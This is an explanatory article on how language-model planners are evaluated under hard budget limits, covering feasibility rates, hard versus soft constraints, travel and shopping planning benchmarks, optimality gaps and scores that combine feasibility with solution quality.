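# Constraint violations by language-model planners: feasibility and solution quality under hard budget limits

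## Plans, objectives and hard budgets

Budget-constrained planning means choosing actions when each one has a cost and the total may not exceed a fixed limit. A charity does this when it chooses which projects to fund from one year's income, as does a traveller who has to fit flights and hotels into a fixed sum. The mathematics is old, and conventional software handles many such problems well. More recently, people have begun to bring them to large language models, which are programs trained on text that answer requests written in ordinary language. A planner is any system that proposes a set or sequence of actions, and the planners discussed here are language models, in the simplest case one model working alone.

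Language models are appealing as planners because planning problems usually arrive as prose, which a model can take as it stands. In their survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) point out that the traditional route requires translating the problem into mathematics before using a solver, which is conventional software that searches for the best solution to a formally stated problem. But the survey lists no formal guarantees for answers that a model works out by itself. A plan may look complete and carefully costed but still exceed the budget limit, or it may stay within the limit but be a poor plan.

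### The problem in symbols

Write x for a plan and cost(x) for the amount of the limited resource that the plan uses. The objective, f(x), is the number to make as large as possible, and B is the budget. The problem is then:

maximise f(x)
subject to cost(x) ≤ B
and to every other hard constraint on x.

The variable x can represent many kinds of plan. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe mention trades in a portfolio, a schedule and an allocation of resources. Their standard form minimises instead of maximising, which is equivalent because the plan that minimises −f(x) also maximises f(x).

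Usually cost(x) is the sum of the costs of the actions in the plan, so two plans with the same number of actions can differ in cost. *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) gives two six-step plans for rearranging toy blocks, one costing 14 and the other 11, so only the second would fit a budget of 12.

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems from business planning, illustrates the other constraints with a company deciding which facilities to open. The open facilities must cover every customer's demand, none may exceed its capacity, and there can be special rules, for instance that facility B must open if facility A does. Each rule is simple on its own, but it is hard to satisfy all of them with one decision.

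A plan is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint, including the budget, and the feasible set contains all such plans. This set doesn't depend on the objective, so changing an item's value may change which plan is best but not which plans are allowed. The feasible set can be empty. For example, *TREK* (2026), a collection of trip-planning tasks, deliberately includes some whose budget is below the lowest achievable cost, so no itinerary is feasible.

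Slack is the part of the budget that a plan leaves unspent, B − cost(x). A plan with zero slack spends the budget exactly, and a plan with negative slack is infeasible. A planner may leave slack as a safety margin against mistakes in adding up the costs.

A closely related problem in classical AI planning, where the order of actions matters, is oversubscription planning, in which the budget is too small to reach every goal and the planner has to choose among them. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that reaches every hard goal at a total cost within the bound, and treats further soft goals as optional. It assigns no numerical value to the soft goals because people's preferences among them are difficult to elicit. Using f assumes that someone has already decided what each plan is worth.

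### Four items and a budget of 100

Suppose the budget is 100 and a buyer can choose from four items, taking each one whole or not at all. Item A costs 50 and is worth 60 points. B costs 35 and is worth 40, C costs 30 and is worth 33, and D costs 20 and is worth 21. There are sixteen possible plans, including buying nothing, and thirteen are feasible. The table gives the most important ones.

| Plan | Cost | Points | Slack | Under a hard budget of 100 |
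|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + C | 80 | 93 | 20 | feasible |
| A + B | 85 | 100 | 15 | feasible |
| A + C + D | 100 | 114 | 0 | feasible, and the best |
| A + B + D | 105 | 121 | −5 | infeasible |
| A + B + C | 115 | 133 | −15 | infeasible |
| A + B + C + D | 135 | 154 | −35 | infeasible |

Buying A + C + D earns 114 points and spends the whole budget, as good plans often do when leftover money could have bought something. The obvious method is to rank the items by points per unit of cost (A, B, C, D) and buy down the list. This gives A + B, for 100 points, and leaves 15, which is too little for either remaining item. To do better, the buyer has to replace B, the second-best bargain, with C and D, which costs 15 more and adds 14 points.

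The plan A + B + D would score 121, 7 points more than the best feasible plan, and it exceeds the budget by only 5. But under a hard budget it is worthless, because nobody can carry it out.

This is a small case of the knapsack problem. With four items, a person can check every combination by hand, but each additional item doubles the number of combinations, and thirty items give more than a billion.

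Feasibility depends on both the plan and the budget. If the budget falls to 90, A + C + D becomes infeasible even though the plan is unchanged. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) studies this situation with the added rule that the new plan may use only actions from the old one, in their old order. In the example, the best reduction drops D and keeps A + C, for 93 points, whereas a buyer who started afresh would choose A + B, for 100. The paper proves that the yes-or-no version of the reduction problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every large instance.

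### Hard and soft limits

A plan that exceeds a hard limit by any amount is unusable, while a plan that exceeds a soft limit is only penalized for the excess. Zhang and Liu give a missed train as an example of breaking a hard limit and a slightly exceeded budget as an example of breaking a soft one, so a limit on money is not necessarily hard. A family can overrun its holiday budget a little with only mild regret, but a purchase of 105 on a prepaid card holding 100 will be declined. Whoever sets the task therefore has to state which kind of limit applies.

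Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, consider a model that answers questions using paid tools, such as financial data services, under a hard budget. They multiply the quality of its answer, a number from 0 to 1, by a factor that equals 1 if total spending is at most B and 0 otherwise, so even a perfect answer scores zero if it goes over budget. Tso and colleagues are equally strict about constraints in general, and classify a solution that violates one constraint the same way as a solution that violates all of them.

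A common soft version subtracts a penalty in proportion to the overspend:

score(x) = f(x) − λ × max(0, cost(x) − B)

λ is the penalty for each unit of overspending, and the best plan in the four-item example depends heavily on it. At λ = 1, the buyer should take all four items, for 154 − 35 = 119 points. At λ = 1.3, the best choice is A + B + D, with 114.5 points. A + C + D is best only when λ is above 1.4, and from there on the soft and hard problems have the same answer. When the penalty is low enough, overspending is the correct choice in the soft problem, so a planner that treats a hard limit as a soft one will choose plans that the hard limit makes worthless.

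Many tasks have both hard and soft constraints. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) describes a small formal language for scheduling problems in which hard constraints determine which schedules are feasible and weighted penalties rank the feasible ones. A schedule that breaks a hard constraint is therefore infeasible, however well it scores on the penalties.

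A plan that exceeds a hard budget is unusable, so all its value is lost. An overly cautious planner produces a usable plan that only scores lower than the best feasible one, by 14 points if it stops at A + B, but this shortfall can't be detected from the plan alone.

### Three ways to use a language model

The most direct use is to have the model write the plan, as Tso and colleagues do in their test. The model receives the problem in ordinary language and returns its decisions in a fixed format, in a single turn, with no solver and no feedback. It would read the prices of A, B, C and D and answer "A, C, D". The model must both search for a good combination and do the arithmetic. A verifier, a program that recomputes the costs and the objective and checks every constraint, can then examine the answer. The verifier in *ConstraintBench* ignores any objective value the model reports.

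In the second use, conventional software makes a first plan and the model improves it. *AgentSense* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a city that pays people to collect data as they move about. The objective rewards plentiful data spread evenly over places and times, and total payments may not exceed B. A conventional planner produces a schedule that respects the budget. Language models, several in the full system, then revise the schedule by adding or removing a worker or changing a route, for example after a road has closed.

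The first plan serves as a baseline. Suppose it is A + B. The model can return it unchanged, which is safe but gains nothing. Adding D would gain 21 points but exceed the budget, while a similar-looking edit, replacing B with C and D, would gain 14 points and stay within it.

The third use leaves the search to a solver. The model only writes the formal problem, usually as program code that specifies the objective, the prices and the limit. If the formal problem is right, a solver that runs to completion can prove that no feasible plan is better than the one it returns. However, the model can make mistakes when it translates the problem. If it enters the cost of D as 15 instead of 20, the solver will return A + B + D and prove it optimal for the misstated problem, although the plan really costs 105. Peran and colleagues call such errors silent formulation failures, because the code runs without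 reporting an error.

Their survey uses slightly different categories. It counts repeated improvement of candidate solutions as direct optimisation, and its third category is the use of models to invent reusable algorithms, which is less relevant to a single plan under a single budget.

### Budgets in the problem and budgets in the work

A trip budget is part of the planning problem. The traveller states a sum, the planner proposes an itinerary, and a program or a person adds up the prices. *TREK* works this way and uses the same cost model to set the budget and score the answer. Planning spends none of the budget, so the planner can draft and discard itineraries that are too expensive, and only the final one is scored.

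Other budgets shrink as the work goes on. They matter for agents, which are language models that act in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and reading the result before the next step. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, write the bookkeeping as

b(t+1) = b(t) − κ(a(t))

where b(t) is the budget that remains at turn t and κ(a(t)) is the cost of the action taken there. That cost may be one unit per step, the number of tool calls, or the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. There are no free drafts under this rule.

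Planners also don't always know the costs in advance. Liu and colleagues imagine a financial analyst who gives an agent a spending limit for each company it researches. Web searches cost almost nothing, but the agent may need many of them. Official filings cost a moderate amount, and one request to a premium data service can use most of the budget. The agent can make purchases that each look sensible at the time and still have too little left for the rest of the job.

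*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides budgets differently, into internal and external. An internal budget covers the computation the agent uses, mainly tokens, and an external budget covers what its actions commit in the world, such as money, time or stock. An internal budget always runs down as the agent works, but an external budget may not. A purchasing agent that places real orders every week spends money as it goes, while an agent that only proposes a trip has not yet spent the trip's price.

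A hard limit on the resources an agent uses while running must be enforced somehow. In *R^3-Bench* (2026), where an agent shares one computation budget among several problems, the software checks the remaining budget before each command that uses it. Once the budget is exhausted, the software blocks further such commands, although the agent can still record its final answers. An agent that plans badly therefore leaves work unfinished. Lamb and colleagues include a training rule that instead lets the agent exceed the limit, then gives it zero reward even if it completed the task.

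Commercial products use the word "budget" more loosely. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance that Claude models see as a running countdown, and calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting cuts off any single response that grows too long. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide from the same company, explains a stricter control that pauses an agent when its spending reaches a set amount. The system checks spending between requests to the model, so a request that exceeds the cap still finishes. In the guide's demonstration, the agent spends $0.12 under a $0.10 cap. A user who can't spend more than $0.10 therefore has to set a lower cap and accept that some of the budget may go unspent.

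## Feasibility rate: counting the plans that can be used

The feasibility rate is the share of attempts that yield a feasible plan. A planner with 60 feasible plans in 100 attempts has a rate of 60%.

The feasibility rate is older than language models. Many conventional search algorithms make random choices, so researchers run them repeatedly and count how often they succeed. The rules of a 2006 contest in constrained optimisation, held at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation, defined a "feasible rate" as the share of runs that found at least one feasible solution. A "success rate" also required the solution to come extremely close to the best known value. An algorithm in that contest could try many thousands of candidates in one run, but a language model usually submits a single final plan, so it gets no credit for a feasible draft it discarded.

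### Choices that change the number

Reported feasibility rates can differ for the same answers, most obviously because verifiers check different things. *TREK* has nine kinds of check for a trip plan. One covers needs that the traveller never states but that follow from who is travelling, such as the facilities a disabled traveller requires. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 was the strongest of the 15 models tested. It met these unstated needs on only 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, but passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time. Its plans were fully feasible 46.2% of the time. A verifier that checked only the stated requirements would have given the same plans a higher rate.

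The feasibility rate also depends on which tasks are counted. The 46.2% covers the 533 tasks in *TREK* that have a solution. For the other 267, the right answer is a refusal with the correct reason. If those tasks were included in the denominator, a perfect planner would have a feasibility rate of only 66.6%.

Some answers are unreadable because the model stopped early or broke the required format. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) reran three common prompting methods on travel tasks and found that 12–18% of the outputs were malformed. Suppose 15 of 100 answers are unreadable and 51 are feasible. The feasibility rate is 51% if unreadable answers count as failures and 60% if the researcher drops them. The lower figure is the better guide for a user, who can't use an unreadable plan. But it mixes formatting errors with planning errors, so it helps to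 report the unreadable share as well.

The feasibility rate also ignores the size of an overrun. Imagine two planners that each keep to a budget of 100 in 70 of 100 attempts. When the first planner fails it spends 101 or 102, and when the second fails it spends about 140. A user could probably rescue the first by telling it that the budget is 98, at the price of a little slack, but the second would need a much larger safety margin. The average relative overrun among the over-budget plans,

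(cost(x) − B) / B,

separates them, at about 1.5% and 40%. Some systems use this information in training even though the headline score leaves it out. Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, train a travel planner with a reward that falls in proportion to the overspend, then report a pass rate that treats all overruns alike.

### Passing most checks and failing most plans

A single violation makes a plan infeasible, so a planner can pass nearly all of its individual checks and still produce few usable plans. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, a benchmark that many later studies use, therefore report two kinds of rate:

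micro rate = checks passed in all plans / checks made in all plans
macro rate = plans that pass every check / all plans

If the checks cover every hard constraint, the macro rate is the feasibility rate.

If ten plans have ten checks each and 90 of the 100 checks pass, the micro rate is 90%. If all ten failures are in one plan, the other nine pass every check, so the macro rate is also 90%. But if each plan has one failure, the macro rate is zero. More generally, with k checks per plan and a micro rate of m, the macro rate can be as high as m and as low as 1 − k(1 − m), or zero if that is negative.

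Real failures usually fall between these extremes. If a plan passes each check with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it passes ten checks with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and twenty checks with probability 12%. For 90% of ten-check plans to be feasible, the planner would have to pass each check almost 99% of the time.

GPT-4-Turbo's results on *TravelPlanner* fit this pattern well, with a micro rate of 80.6% and a macro rate of 15.2% on one group of eight checks. Eight independent checks with a pass rate of 80.6% would give a macro rate of 18%, so errors scattered at random would explain most of the gap. Xie and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that models fail to consider the constraints together, and they may be right. The micro rate is still useful for finding which constraints cause trouble.

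### TravelPlanner, from 2024 to 2026

*TravelPlanner* contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, with 1,000 of them reserved for the final test. The planner uses six search tools to look up flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay in a fixed database of about four million records. In an easier mode, called sole-planning, the planner receives the relevant records with the request. Human annotators wrote a valid plan for every request. Xie and colleagues then used the costs of those plans to reset the budgets, because the original budgets might have been too generous.

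The benchmark has two main groups of constraints. Its "hard constraints" are the traveller's stated requirements: the budget and, in more difficult requests, the cuisine, room type, house rules or means of transport. Its eight "commonsense constraints" usually go unstated. For example, a plan may not repeat a restaurant, leave a night without accommodation or include a hotel that isn't in the database. A plan must satisfy both groups, so all of them are hard constraints in the sense used earlier. The benchmark's final pass rate is a feasibility rate because it is the share of requests for which the planner delivers a plan that satisfies every constraint.

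In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo had a final pass rate of 0.6% when it had to look up the information itself and 4.4% in sole-planning mode, where it did not. Even in the easier mode, it passed the budget check on 37.4% of the easy requests and 25.1% of the hard ones. A simple program that looked for low costs met all the stated requirements on 31.8% of the test requests, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo. But none of the program's plans passed all the commonsense checks, so its final pass rate was zero.

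A low budget pass rate can reflect incomplete plans as well as expensive ones. Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* that a plan which fails a commonsense check gets no feedback on the hard constraints, because calculating them depends on the commonsense criteria. For instance, a plan without a hotel has no meaningful total cost. The scoring could also introduce errors when GPT-4-Turbo converts each written plan into a structured form for the verifier. *TREK* avoids this step by having the planner return a structured itinerary.

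Researchers still use *TravelPlanner* in 2026. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) chose it as the main testbed partly because few newer benchmarks have as many test tasks. Scores have risen enormously, but the best systems also get more help:

- Bui and colleagues use one trained model in several roles, with a coordinator that divides up the trip and others that plan the separate days. A conventional program keeps track of the shared budget and rejects any choice that would exceed it.
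- Jeong and colleagues have a model turn the request into a series of conditions and check each one before moving on. Software removes the options that break a constraint before the model chooses among the rest.
- *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) supplies the relevant records, and the planner receives messages from the evaluator about individual checks on complete draft plans.

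| Source and date | Model and method | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo, finding its own information | 0.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo, sole-planning | 4.4% |
| Bui and colleagues, March 2026 | Qwen3-8B, several roles and a budget monitor | 52.65% |
| Jeong and colleagues, May 2026 | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, alternating reasoning and actions (ReAct) | 7.2% |
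| Jeong and colleagues, May 2026 | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, conditions and filtered options | 61.7% |
| Jeong and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-4o, conditions and filtered options | 65.6% |
| *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, October 2026 | Qwen3-4B, evaluator feedback, 50 requests | 16% |
| *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, evaluator feedback, 50 requests | 90% |

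Gemini's score rises from 7.2% to 61.7% when the method changes. Part of that gain comes from the software that filters the options, so the 61.7% describes the whole system and is weaker evidence of the model's own ability to keep to a budget. The last two rows use the same method with different models, and the choice of model also makes a very large difference. The rise from 4.4% to 90% can't be credited to better models alone, though, because GPT-4-Turbo got no feedback from the evaluator.

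### DeepPlanning and its global limits

*DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a more detailed test with 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The tasks are meant to limit total time and money across the whole plan, so that a small change to one part can make the rest infeasible.

In the travel tasks, the planner must write an itinerary to the minute, with no gaps or overlaps, and add up its cost. Taxis are priced per vehicle, trains per person and hotels per room per night. In a sample plan for three people, which costs 2,923 yuan in total, train tickets at 67 yuan each come to 201 yuan each way, and the two hotel rooms the group needs, at 441 yuan each, come to 882 yuan. A planner that copies every price correctly can still go over budget if it multiplies one of them by the wrong number.

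The travel scoring combines 21 commonsense checks, in eight groups, with the traveller's personal requirements. Each group earns an eighth of the commonsense score only if all its checks pass. The personal score is 1 if the plan meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The composite score averages the commonsense and personal scores. "Case accuracy" is the share of plans that are perfect on both, so it is the feasibility rate for this test. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, had a composite score of 85.8 but a case accuracy of 35.0%. It met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of cases, so 48.3% of its plans met those requirements but failed a commonsense check, such as one on opening times or connections.

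Case accuracy in the shopping tasks differs from the feasibility rate because it also depends on solution quality. The planner fills a cart from a list of requirements, using coupons where they help, and must find the optimal cart. Zhang and colleagues adjust the product data so that each task has exactly one. A cart that meets every requirement and fits the budget still fails if a cheaper one exists, just as A + B would fail in the four-item example although the buyer could afford it. The feasibility rate is therefore at least as high as case accuracy.

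In the 3 March 2026 update of the *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, which is run by the Qwen team that built the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 61.5% on travel and 56.2% on shopping. The same update revised some shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers in the key. GPT-5.2's shopping score rose from 54.2% to 61.4% and the older GPT-5's fell from 44.2% to 42.1%, while their travel scores stayed the same. Mistakes in a benchmark can evidently change a score by several points.

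By October, a much smaller model had reached similar scores with better software around it. In *HGM-Dual*, Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) left GPT-5.4-mini unchanged and had another model repeatedly rewrite its harness, the prompts, tools and workflow it works through. Its case accuracy rose from 25.0% to 64.4% on travel and from 50.8% to 66.7% on shopping. Half of the 120 tasks in each domain had also been used for tuning, which could have inflated the results. But on the 60 travel tasks not used for tuning, the share of plans with any error fell from 73.3% to 34.6%, so the improvement carried over to new tasks.

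The same method did much less for another model, Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B. Its composite travel score rose from 32 to 42, meaning its plans had fewer faults on average, but its case accuracy stayed at 1.6%, so hardly any more of them were usable. All of these models have since been superseded, so these 2026 scores are probably not the limit of what is now possible.

### Delivered, on target, feasible or improved

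Other measures can look like feasibility rates. For example, the earlier buyer with a budget of 100 might already have the plan A + B, worth 100 points, and hope to reach at least 110. Four attempts to help might turn out as follows.

| Answer | Plan delivered | Reaches 110 points | Feasible | Usable improvement on A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text | no | no | no | no |
| A + B | yes | no | yes | no |
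| A + B + D | yes | yes | no | no |
| A + C + D | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The delivery rate is 75%, and the improvement rate is 25%. The rate of reaching the target and the feasibility rate are both 50%, but they come from different pairs of answers. A "success rate" in a paper could be any of these four rates, so readers need to check how it is defined before comparing it with another study's.

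Delivery is the easiest to achieve. In one group of tasks in *Behavior2Trip* (2026), a benchmark based on inferring travellers' preferences from their past behaviour, GPT-4.1 delivered a properly structured itinerary 95.8% of the time, but only 2.2% of its plans satisfied every constraint. A system can also identify the constraints without satisfying them. In the experiment with evaluator feedback on *TravelPlanner*, the systems using Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified all the relevant constraints at nearly the same rate, 84% and 86%, but their final pass rates were 16% and 90%, as shown in the earlier table.

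At the other extreme, a planner that always returned the safe plan, A + B, would have a feasibility rate of 100% and an improvement rate of 0%.

### How much a small test can tell

Suppose a planner produces 6 feasible plans in 20 trials. The observed rate is 30%, but with so few trials luck plays a large part. The Wilson score interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, has the endpoints

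[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here p = 0.3 and n = 20, which gives (0.396 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 15% to 52%. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, roughly 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the planner's true rate.

So 20 trials can't show whether the planner usually fails or succeeds about half the time. They also can't show that another planner with 10 successes in 20 is better, because its interval runs from 30% to 70%. With 300 successes in 1,000 trials, the observed rate would still be 30%, but the interval would shrink to 27–33%. A planner that fails all 20 trials could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

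A small test can be enough to establish a large difference. On 50 requests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 90% (interval 79–96%) and Qwen3-4B scored 16% (interval 8–29%), so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Small differences are harder to establish. The shopping harness that Paul and colleagues obtained after 4,000 trial plans scored 66.7%, while an earlier one, obtained after 1,000, scored 70.8%, a difference of five tasks out of 120.

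The Wilson formula assumes independent trials. Running a model four times on the same 120 tasks, as Zhang and colleagues do, averages out some of the model's randomness, but it doesn't provide 480 different tasks. If the 120 are unusually easy, the measured rate will be too high in every run. Scores also vary between runs of the same system. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a typical standard deviation of 0.023 on *DeepPlanning* travel tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even after averaging four runs, the study treats a difference below 0.035 as noise. It mostly compares systems on the same machine on the same night, because the score of an unchanged system could drift by as much as 0.05 between nights.

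## Gain, optimality gap and scores that combine them with feasibility

The feasibility rate doesn't measure how good the feasible plans are. To measure that, researchers compare a plan's objective value with a reference value, which may come from the user's existing plan, a simple algorithm, or the best possible plan. The choice of reference can change whether a plan looks impressive or mediocre.

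### Choosing a reference

Write x₀ for a baseline plan, r for a reference plan and f* for the highest objective that any feasible plan can reach. Then

gain(x) = 100 × (f(x) − f(x₀)) / f(x₀)
normalised utility(x) = f(x) / f(r)
optimality gap(x) = 100 × (f* − f(x)) / f*

These formulas assume a positive objective to be maximized. If the objective is to be minimized, the signs in the gain and the gap reverse.

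In the four-item example, A + B is worth 100 points and the best feasible plan, A + C + D, is worth 114. With A + B as the baseline, A + C + D has a gain of 14%, a normalised utility of 1.14 and an optimality gap of zero. A + B has no gain and a gap of 12.3%.

A good baseline leaves little room for gain. If the baseline is 12.3% short of the optimum, the largest possible gain is 14%, and if it is 1% short, the largest is just over 1%. Guo and colleagues gave their city-sensing system starting plans from six conventional methods. On the smallest tasks, the system improved random plans by 2.775% on average, but plans from the strongest method by only 0.167%. Despite their larger gain, the improved random plans had an average objective of 4.630, which was worse than the 4.780 at which the strongest method's plans started.

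Percentage gains also depend on any constant included in the objective. If the buyer in the example received an extra 900 points regardless of what it bought, the totals would become 1,000 and 1,014, and the gain would shrink from 14% to 1.4% although the decision is the same. A 1% gain on one task can therefore matter more than a 10% gain on another.

Normalised utility has a similar weakness when the reference comes from an imperfect algorithm. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) asked models to choose public projects under a budget, and divided the voters' total utility by the total from a greedy algorithm. This is the algorithm that stopped at A + B in the four-item example, so scores can exceed 1. They later added conflicts between projects, which made the task harder for the models but also made the greedy algorithm a much weaker reference. With the prompt that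 asked for greedy selection, Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 0.59 to 0.865. The weaker reference probably explains at least part of that rise.

The optimality gap avoids an arbitrary baseline, but calculating it requires knowing the optimum. Tso and colleagues discard every task for which Gurobi, a commercial solver, can't prove its answer optimal. Their gaps are therefore exact, but they exclude problems too hard for the solver. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark in which models write programs to solve large planning problems, keeps such cases. Gurobi had an hour for each of 900 test cases, and in 471 of them it found a feasible plan without proving it optimal. In those cases, the median distance between its best plan and its bound on what any plan could achieve was 24.3%.

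Suppose a solver has found a plan worth 100 and has proved only that no plan can exceed 124. If a model's plan is also worth 100, its gap against this reference is zero, but the plan could be as much as 19% below the true optimum. If the model finds a plan worth 110, its gap is −10%, which shows only that the reference wasn't optimal.

Another option is to use the best result on record. *SAT Solving for Power Peak Minimization* (2026), a study of assembly lines, takes the best feasible result that any of its methods found, including results for the same line under tighter resource limits. This is valid because a plan that fits a tight limit also fits a looser one. But a new record then increases the gap of every other method, even though their plans haven't changed.

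### Averages over different tasks

An infeasible plan has no meaningful gap, so researchers usually average the gap over feasible plans only. Two planners that fail on different tasks then get averages over different sets of tasks. This selection effect can put the worse planner ahead, as in this invented case:

| Task | Gap of planner P | Gap of planner Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% |
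| 3 | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | infeasible |
| 5 | 12% | infeasible |
| 6 | 14% | infeasible |
| Average over feasible plans | 7% | 3% |
| Average over tasks 1–3 | 2% | 3% |
| Average if a failure counts as 100% | 7% | 51.5% |

P is better on every task, but its average gap is more than twice Q's because P's average includes the three difficult tasks, which Q failed to solve.

The same thing may be happening in *ConstraintBench*. Claude Opus 4.6's feasible plans reached 96.0% of the optimal objective on average, compared with 93.8% for GPT-5.2, but Opus produced feasible plans on only 49% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 on 64%. The two models differed most on vehicle routing, where GPT-5.2 had sixteen feasible plans and Opus had two. Routing plans were also among the poorest, with a median gap of 9.85% across all models. If every routing plan had that gap, leaving them out would narrow the difference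 between the two models from 2.2 percentage points to about 1.8. So selection on routing tasks could explain a little of Opus's lead, but we can't tell from the published averages how much of the rest is real.

The effect doesn't always favour the planner that fails more. In facility location, 85% of the models' plans were feasible, but the median gap was 9.41%. A weak planner that succeeded mainly on tasks like these would have a poor average gap. Tso and colleagues find only a weak relation between how hard it is to satisfy a domain's constraints and how hard it is to optimise within them.

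One fix is to compare planners only on the tasks that both solved. *Accelerating Vehicle Routing via AI-Initialized Genetic Algorithms* (2025) does this for delivery routes, averaging route costs over the problems for which every method found a feasible solution. This excludes few problems, since even its fastest runs usually succeed on more than 95% of them. When feasibility rates are lower, the shared set can be very small. Opus produced feasible plans for 98 of 200 tasks and GPT-5.2 for 128, so they could have as few as 26 solved tasks in common. The shared set also tends to contain the easier tasks, and a comparison limited to it ignores failures.

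The other repair is to give each failure a value. Researchers who study conventional solvers have a standard way of doing so, the primal gap. *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) defines it for a feasible solution as, in essence,

|f* − f(x)| / max(|f*|, |f(x)|)

and sets it to 1, or 100%, for as long as the solver has found no solution. *Solving the Aircraft Disassembly Scheduling Problem* (2026) follows the same convention. In the table this gives Q an average of 51.5%, which reflects its three failures.

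But counting each failure as a 100% gap is a choice. If the user can fall back on a baseline plan with a 20% gap, each failure should count as 20%, which makes Q's average 11.5%. P still does better, but by a much smaller margin. *SAT Solving for Power Peak Minimization* averages over feasible plans only and reports the result alongside the share of tasks solved. This avoids choosing a value for failures but leaves the reader with two numbers.

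### When the mean and the median disagree

Even on a fixed set of tasks, an average gap can mislead. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports a median gap of 4.3% and a mean of 747.1% for GPT-5.5. The mean can be this far above the median when the objective is a cost or penalty to minimise, because the gap then has no upper limit and can be very large when the optimum is small. If the best schedule has a penalty of 2 and the model's has 60, the gap is 2,900%. One such schedule among nineteen with gaps of 4% produces a mean of 149%, while the median stays at 4%. When the objective is a positive value to maximise, the gap can't exceed 100%, so a single bad plan raises the mean less.

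The median has the opposite fault, because it hides bad plans. In the bin-packing tasks of *ConstraintBench*, the median gap was 0.00%, but 12 of the 32 feasible plans were more than 5% from the optimum, and a user who carries out every plan would bear the losses from those 12 too.

The primal gap divides by the larger of the two values, which limits the influence of extreme cases without ignoring them. The 2,900% becomes 97%, and the mean of the twenty schedules drops from 149% to 8.5%. But a schedule thirty times worse than the best gets almost the same score as one a hundred times worse. Reporting the median together with the share of plans beyond a threshold such as 5% would give a user more information than any single average.

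### Combining feasibility and quality

A cautious planner produces a feasible plan 95% of the time, with an average gain of 1% over the baseline. A bold planner does so 60% of the time, with an average gain of 2%. Each planner is better on one measure, and the two measures can be combined into a score in several ways.

The simplest combined score is the feasibility rate multiplied by the gain, which is 0.95 for the cautious planner and 1.20 for the bold one. These are the average gains when the user replaces every failed plan with the baseline. This calculation is valid only if the gain is averaged over only feasible plans. If failures have already been counted as zero gain, multiplying by the feasibility rate penalises them twice.

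Multiplying the feasibility rate by normalised utility instead of gain can reverse the result. Damle and Faltings use such a product, though their compliance rate also covers formatting. With utility normalised to the baseline, the cautious planner scores 0.95 × 1.01 = 0.96 and the bold one 0.60 × 1.02 = 0.61. The result can change because zero utility means that the user has no plan at all, while zero gain means that they still have the baseline plan.

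*CO-Bench* (2025), which tests algorithms that language models write, also scores a failure as zero and averages it with the other scores. A score of 1 matches the reference solution. *SpecEvo* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, points out that the zero replaces the final score and not the raw objective. This matters because a raw cost of zero would look like a perfect plan.

*HeuriGym* (2025) uses a weighted harmonic mean instead. Its Quality-Yield Index is

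QYI = (1 + β²) × Q × Y / (β² × Q + Y)

where Y is the share of tasks with a feasible solution and Q is the average quality of those solutions relative to an expert's, with anything better than the expert's counting as 1. A larger β gives more weight to feasibility, and the default is 1. If the expert's plans are 2% better than the baseline, the cautious planner scores 0.97 and the bold one 0.75. The bold planner leads only when β is below about 0.13, so the choice of β amounts to a judgement about how bad a violation is, though not one that translates easily into money. If no plan is feasible, Q is undefined, and *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) sets the index to zero.

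Another score is the share of all tasks for which the plan is both feasible and close to the optimum. It avoids the selection effect because every task stays in the denominator. *ConstraintBench* uses a threshold of 0.1%, and Opus and GPT-5.2 are practically tied at 21.5% and 21.0%. *FrontierOR* counts programs that are feasible and within 1% of the reference. Qwen3.8-Max's programs were feasible more often than Kimi K3's (44% against 39%), but Kimi K3 had more that also met the 1% threshold (35% against 32%).

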